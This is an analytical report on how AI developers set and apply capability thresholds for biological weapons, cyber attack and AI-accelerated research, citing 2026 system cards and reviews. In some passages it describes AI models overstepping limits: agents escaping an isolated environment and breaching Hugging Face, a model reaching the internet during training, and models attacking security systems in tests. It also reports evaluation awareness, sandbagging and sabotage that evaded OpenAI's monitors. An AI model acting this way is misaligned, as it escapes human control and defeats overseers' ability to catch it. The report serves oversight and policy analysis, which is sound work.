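Anthropic took a cautious approach to Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) reports planning trials, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and several tests of virology and other biological knowledge. Based on these results, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections intended for models that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in a press report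 reproduced by Longterm Wiki that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a dangerous virus with the model's help.

A **precautionary designation** is a decision to treat a model as above a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below. OpenAI made one in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The company applied its safeguards for High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

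The case for this practice is that failing to protect a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than protecting a harmless one. The first could lead to many deaths, while the second means that some biologists will have legitimate questions refused. OpenAI tries to reduce the burden on biologists by offering GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations it has approved.

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the 2025 designations probably came before models gave novices much practical help. They do not show that Anthropic was wrong to act, because they don't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. However, customers may take a designation as a finding that the model is dangerous, when the company has found only that its tests can't determine whether it is.

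A designation also protects people only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in 2026.

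### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic was judging its models against two thresholds, one for help with known weapons and one for help in creating new ones. Anthropic's current policy defines them as follows:

- **CB-1, known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
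- **CB-2, novel weapons:** the model can take the place of the scarce human experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons with consequences comparable to, or worse than, those of COVID-19.

For CB-2, the policy specifies a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do what, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic names the user, the resources and a fixed baseline, which many published thresholds leave out. Testers still have to judge when a model has replaced a specialist.

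Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, had probably crossed CB-1. One reason, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's system card, is that the model could provide specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This is indirect evidence, because CB-1 concerns people with only basic training, and the novices in the 2025 trial often could not use what models knew. Anthropic's conclusion still goes further than its finding on Opus 4, where it said only that it could not rule the danger out.

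The decision on CB-2 was closer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the more powerful Mythos 5, says neither model crosses the threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with its judgment on CB-2 because the threshold requires a model to replace a specialist, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that.

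Anthropic had changed this part of the definition two weeks before it published the card in June. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on this point a model has to be more capable to meet the new definition. An outsider could reasonably ask whether Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old threshold.

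Anthropic relied partly on its decision about Mythos 5 when making later ones. It judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Because this assessment was relative, any mistake in judging Mythos 5 could easily have carried over to Opus 5.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, probably falls short of CB-2. Most of the evidence came from people who tried to use the model for weapons-related work and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of when its technical advice was right. But fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

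The reviewers also suspect poor elicitation in one automated test of RNA sequence design. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had arranged one for other dangers.

Skilled users are also a practical concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Trials with novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help skilled users like these.

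### When the tests are no longer hard enough

Some AI models now score far above human experts on some written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test and improved slightly on one other biology test, but it did worse on two, so SecureBio found no distinct step change. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

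When a model scores almost three times as high as experts, a few more points do little to show whether it has reached a threshold set at expert level. *Section 2*, more notes on the Mythos Preview card, says the model had saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, meaning they were too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic now gives less weight to pass-or-fail thresholds and more to an overall judgement of risk. That may be sensible when the tests are too easy, but an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check.

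General tests have the same problem. METR estimates a model's **time horizon**, which is one hour if the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The figure rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, testers see too few failures to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, so they cannot tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

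OpenAI has started drawing harder questions from open-ended research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot rely on memory. Another test has models invent methods in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

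Such material is hard to collect, so the tests are small. In a simplified version of Bio-Probe with 21 yes-or-no answers, a model that guessed at random would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. Trials with people can still measure much more progress, since only about one novice in 17 completed the core tasks in 2025. But these trials take months, and SecureBio had less than three weeks.

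### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to recognise that someone may be testing it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI examined one training run in which the model's rate of showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Figures like these could be too low, because a model might recognise a test without showing it.

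A model that recognises it is being tested could sandbag, by refusing more often or deliberately doing badly, though recognising a test does not mean it will. Biology tests may be particularly easy to recognise, because few ordinary users ask a long series of expert questions about dangerous viruses.

Testers can look for inconsistencies in a model's results. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores and to compare results from different kinds of assessment. A model that does well in general biology but fails only on questions about weapons may be hiding what it knows. Further training on the task might bring out a hidden ability, though Open Philanthropy listed the reliability of this method as an open question. Anthropic's policy says the company cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own safety standard for misaligned models, partly because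 AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A high score on a sound test is good evidence of ability, because a model cannot consistently solve hard problems that are beyond it. Low scores are much less reliable, because a model may score below its ability, yet developers depend on them when they declare a model safely below a threshold.

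## Declaring a threshold crossed: cyber attack

Biology tests have mostly left companies unsure whether a model is above a threshold. But in September 2026, OpenAI declared that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for cyber security, and it began releasing the model two days later. By then, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

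### What High and Critical mean

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI places a model at **High** if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model can reach **Critical** in either of two ways:

- With tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to break in.
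- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

At the High threshold, OpenAI is mainly concerned about the number of attacks. At the Critical threshold, it worries that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems. Defenders find attacks based on new flaws or methods especially hard to predict.

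| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model if many staff or systems use it internally | Safeguards and security controls, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | No release | Halt further development until it has |

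The High and Critical levels are closer together than their names suggest. In a later post, OpenAI said High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical then differs mainly in degree, because the model must do this in many critical systems, at all levels of severity and without human help. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many".

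The rule on halting development is also weaker than it first appears, because it lasts only until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines. When the company wrote the rule in April 2025, it had no such standard and no model at that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model got there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The commentary also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, because cyber attack was the only category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

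### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber security, as a precaution |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a cyber test |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and promises to revise its framework |
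| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |
| 27 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that is also at Critical |

Before February, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, so it could apply safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for proof that the model needed them. Later models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, stayed at High.

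In its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion the previous night, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. This was in effect another precautionary designation, but OpenAI kept testing and replaced it with a firm finding 25 days later.

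### The evidence for the September decision

OpenAI summarised its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026) and gave more detail in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had retired the two automated tests it used to check for High, because models had become too good at them. The new evidence came from harder benchmarks and experts who tested Astra on real software.

One benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, but no working exploit. Testers award credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker wants. Astra scored 100%, even when OpenAI set it to its lowest reasoning effort.

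That perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for that flaw if one attempt succeeds completely. A model with a 56% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about an even chance of scoring 100% on all 41 flaws. Astra may also have remembered some answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI concedes that prior exposure to published flaws may have inflated the result.

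To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two zero-days in V8 during the test. These zero-days are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered flaws that nobody had reported.

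The expert-led tests came closest to the definition of Critical. In a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain harmful web pages. The attack could then run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test the model.

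These results show that Astra can attack serious targets. But a browser engine, a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and the published examples do not cover every severity level. OpenAI's framework allows for this gap, because it lets OpenAI decide on all the evidence together without requiring a pass mark on any test. Outsiders can see why OpenAI was worried, but they cannot use the published results to check each part of the definition.

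The tests of browsers and operating systems mainly concern the first route to Critical, finding and exploiting new flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence on whether AI can carry out a whole attack. In its network-attack tests, AI succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May. Both results came well before OpenAI's first warning about Astra, so they are better evidence of progress across the field than of that model's abilities.

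Ten runs are too few to measure the change precisely. If nothing had improved and the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, April would have had three or fewer about 18% of the time. Completing a network attack does not show that the method was new or that the target was well defended, and Critical's second route requires both. Still, the institute has less reason than OpenAI to want a particular result, and success in several complete attacks is hard to explain as recall of a single known flaw.

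### Whether harm came first

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, before OpenAI had placed any model at Critical. OpenAI said in posts in August and September that Astra was not involved, but did not name the models that were. Ana Maria Constantin, a reporter for The Next Web, describes an unreleased OpenAI model in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

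Because Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, none of the models involved can have been rated above High at the time. A model still in testing may have had no formal level, since the framework normally requires an assessment before deployment. Real harm therefore came before the declaration, although a break-in at one company is far below the "severe harm" that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

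This does not mean OpenAI should have declared those models Critical. Models at the High level can already attack well-defended targets, and nobody has shown that this attack needed capabilities beyond that level. OpenAI's clearer failure was where it applied its safeguards. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

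Two later tests support this reading. OpenAI says tests run afterward suggest that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the incident. It also replayed the agents' recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran both tests knowing what had happened, which makes success easier. Even so, 30 hours' warning would have given staff ample time to step in if anyone had been watching.

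OpenAI also tested whether other models would behave similarly. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents had been running in July, and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A model OpenAI had rated High could therefore be quite likely to go beyond its task, which the cyber thresholds do not measure. OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove Astra will be reliable elsewhere, partly because it may recognise tests.

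### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused some work but never stopped developing Astra altogether. After the July break-in, it paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it strengthened its systems. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, often while the model uses tools. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure environments and that it was moving safety work first.

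The formal rule on halting development had little effect on these events. On 7 August, OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its framework calls for extra safeguards when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and OpenAI added them. The duty to halt arose on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold. By then, the company considered the model's protections sufficient for release, which was its reason for not halting. It had restarted its large training run four days before the declaration.

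Whether OpenAI met the rule depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* describes the protections for one model and says they reduce the risk enough. It does not set a general standard for other models. OpenAI could fairly answer that its detailed safeguards for Astra served the rule's purpose. But an employee or regulator checking whether the next model complied would have little to compare it with.

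In a further incident on 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese news report on the company's disclosure, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, longer than its previous halt. The new monitoring made detection much faster than in July, when nobody was watching, but the stricter isolation had still failed.

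OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The company builds it into the systems that run its models, so shutdown does not depend on each research team creating its own mechanism.

### What users can and cannot do

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the released version of Astra as limited to defensive cyber work, such as reviewing code for security problems, and blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to more advanced features, and planned to extend that access to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. Astra's published test scores reflect this wider access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

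OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds automated filters that check for misuse, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

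Other protections are meant to stop Astra from taking harmful actions on its own. Automated monitors check its reasoning and use of tools, and can interrupt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cyber security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a program that uses Astra through OpenAI's developer interface will stop.

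Monitoring is one of the main safeguards Astra needs as a Critical model, but it is less dependable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released at launch, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

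### A cheaper model at the same level

Eight weeks after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI released a second model at that level for much more routine work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reports that Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, half the price of its predecessor and a tenth of Astra's. OpenAI offered it to several groups of paying customers and to outside developers. The company's example of a suitable job is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software.

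Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI's framework allows this because many safeguards can carry over between releases, and a new model does not always need a new safety assessment. Reuse saves a lot of work if the original safeguards are sound, but a weakness in them could affect every model that relies on them.

Terra's lower price could also increase the number of attacks. An attack may require a model to test thousands of possible flaws, most of which lead nowhere. If someone got around Terra's protections, the same budget would buy ten times as many tokens as it would with Astra. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not mention cost, but High is meant to address the danger of more attacks.

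### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they work in. It had expected to make this update before any model reached Critical, but instead it declared both Astra and Terra Critical under the 2025 version.

On 29 October, OpenAI updated a different document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the changes. The Model Spec covers conduct such as honesty and respect for users' intentions, not capability thresholds.

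OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers much of what OpenAI had promised to add to the framework. The post discusses research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI will keep asking for safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These measures may catch problems that a test shortly before release would miss. OpenAI has not yet incorporated them into a new version of the framework with revised cyber thresholds.

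Reports about the staff responsible for this work have added to the uncertainty. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Whether the threshold worked

Supporters of capability thresholds can point to several useful effects. OpenAI had written down in advance which capabilities it considered too dangerous for ordinary safeguards. When a model came close, the company tightened security before it was certain, told the public and delayed parts of the model's development.

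The July incident makes it harder to tell how much of this credit the threshold deserves. The break-in led OpenAI to pause training for two weeks and to add much of the new isolation and monitoring. The warning about Astra then led it to extend those measures to more kinds of work. If the tests of Astra had come first, the threshold might have produced a similar response on its own, but there is no way to know. A smaller incident would probably have created less pressure to spend so much on monitoring.

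The objection that the threshold came late is partly right. OpenAI could discover that Astra was near Critical only by testing it, and the model must have had some of its abilities before those tests. The duties tied to High were not enough, since an experimental model can do damage well before large-scale internal use. Requiring isolation and monitoring for every capable model that uses tools probably would have helped in July, but a lower Critical threshold might not have.

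OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards reduce the risk enough, and restricting Astra's most dangerous features is one way to do that. The complaint that the threshold did not stop the release is therefore less convincing as a criticism of how OpenAI followed its rules. The weakness is that OpenAI makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of its board oversees them. Outside testers can inform that decision, but the framework gives them no power to block a launch.

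OpenAI also has no cyber threshold above Critical. A model much better than Astra at finding and exploiting flaws would get the same label, even if Astra's safeguards could not contain it. Unless the rewritten framework adds a higher level or sets tests that the safeguards must pass, OpenAI will have to notice the difference on its own.

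## A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The next day, Anthropic told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true because, under the current wording, the threshold can be met by either a model's abilities or the pace of the company's progress.

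### Why faster research matters

An **AI research threshold** is a capability threshold for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research and development. Biology and cyber thresholds each concern one kind of attack, while this one concerns the risk, described in OpenAI's threat model for AI research, that any dangerous ability could arrive before its safeguards. For example, a developer might expect its models to be able to replace leading weapons specialists in two years, and need 18 months to prepare safeguards. If research doubles in speed but work on safeguards does not, the models will gain that ability after one year, six months before the safeguards are ready.

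One reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives for watching AI research is that faster AI research could make all the other threats it lists "develop very quickly". The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to measure.

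Doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, but it could lead to a change on that scale if better models did more of the research and produced still better models. Researchers call this process **recursive self-improvement**. It could also fade out if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the lower level was the ability to do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines the gains from using more computation and from using it better.

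People often summarise the higher level as two years of 2018 to 2024 progress in one, and version 2.2 supports that reading. Anthropic estimated that in an average year of that period, developers used 4.2 times as much computation, made their training methods 2.8 times as efficient, and gained another factor of 3 from improvements after pretraining. These multiply to a gain of about 35 times a year. Two such years in one would mean a gain of 35 × 35, or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

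That is a very high bar to meet through research alone. If computation kept growing at 4.2 times a year, better methods would have to produce about a 290-fold gain in a single year, compared with about 8-fold before. But the detailed definition did not mention the cause of the acceleration. It concerned the most capable model in the world, whoever built it, so a rival could in principle have met the threshold by buying an enormous amount of computing power.

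Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept the period but changed the test. A model would meet the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new wording required AI to be the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic would have had to judge how much a model could speed up a whole field.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the 2018 to 2024 baseline and introduced two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if it is plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

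Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept both routes but made the second stricter. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models.

| Version | In force from | What would meet the threshold | Baseline for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (higher level) | May 2025 | Two years' progress in one, observed or projected | Average progress from 2018 to 2024 |
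| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could bring about two years' progress in one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or a doubling plausibly due in large part to AI | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same two routes | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

The July baseline excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown, which the April baseline could include. For example, if the easy discoveries ran out, progress might fall to half its old rate without AI but stay at the old rate with it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April baseline, but it would not satisfy the July baseline because it would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue in such a case, and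 it wanted the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process.

The July rule fits that purpose. Under it, though, a company could get half of its progress from AI while its staff understand less and less about how its models work, and still not meet the threshold by the second route. Anthropic admitted in the same update that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What it takes to double progress

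Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, because research also needs computation. One simple way to show this is to assume that

pace of progress = *L*<sup>*s*</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − *s*</sup>,

where *L* is the amount of effective research labour, *C* is the computation available for research, and *s* is labour's share in producing progress. Both *L* and *C* are relative to what they would have been without AI help. If the share is one half and computation stays on its usual path, doubling progress requires 2<sup>1/0.5</sup>, or four times as much labour. AI would have to make the research staff as productive as a staff four times its size.

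| Assumed share of labour | Increase in labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times |

Nobody knows the right share, and it may change as models improve. Someone who thinks computation is the main constraint can therefore accept large productivity gains and still expect progress to fall far short of doubling.

The same caution applies to figures about code. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. On average, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose half of a research project is coding and AI cannot speed up the other half. If coding becomes 45 times as fast, the project still takes 51% of its original time, so research becomes slightly less than twice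 as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues in a forum post that faster coding can raise total output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. He notes that this is his own opinion and that colleagues disagree. A reader pointed out in reply that the limit also applies to the amount of code. In the example above, a team that used code as it always had would at most double its output of code. A 45-fold increase suggests that Anthropic's engineers now write much more code for each result. Some of this code will be useful, for instance for trying ideas they would once have skipped, but much of it is probably worth less than the code they wrote before.

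### Faster progress without a known cause

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, just short of double the earlier rate. But nobody showed that AI had caused the acceleration. Developers were also spending more on computation and learning to train models to reason.

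According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that also lists a bot as an author, Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up in 2025 but was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration. The faster rate then became part of the baseline for later comparisons. A company that speeds up for reasons other than AI therefore has to go faster still to meet the threshold.

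In April 2026, Anthropic again found faster progress. *Overview*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that progress on the index had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Almost all of that range is above a doubling. Anthropic again believed that human research advances were responsible, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

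In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

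Anthropic later tried to measure research automation more directly. It reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is good evidence that staff were delegating more, but it does not measure how fast the research progressed. Models could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up if they mostly took over tasks that had not been slowing it down.

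The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, also from September, reported no sustained doubling. In that card, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). So Anthropic thought it was below the threshold but much of the way there.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the evidence for a takeoff was weaker than it looked. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Those results are a useful check on figures for code and delegation, since a model that is no better at real research will struggle to speed it up. But flat results at one company do not show that research at another has not accelerated, and Naam wrote before anyone outside Anthropic had published an analysis of its unreleased models.

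### METR's review of Anthropic

METR provided that analysis on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and examined internal data on training, computation and the results of unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

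Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi writes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

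People still direct most of the research. Staff told METR that they use models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and individual productivity gains differ from company-wide gains.

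The two kinds of estimate are far apart under the formula above. With a labour share of one half, making every researcher 12 times as productive would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, its contribution alone raised the pace from 1 to 1.72, which would require only about three times as much effective labour. The employees may be overestimating their gains or counting work that does little to improve the models.

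METR's estimate could also be wrong in either direction. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve fastest on those tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But automating more of the research could speed up progress more than expected from past data. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had no confidence in this conclusion.

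Outsiders can check little of this work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models.

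Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing those details could make the danger worse. The secrecy also benefits Anthropic by protecting its lead and shielding its decision from criticism.

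### Whether Anthropic had already crossed in July

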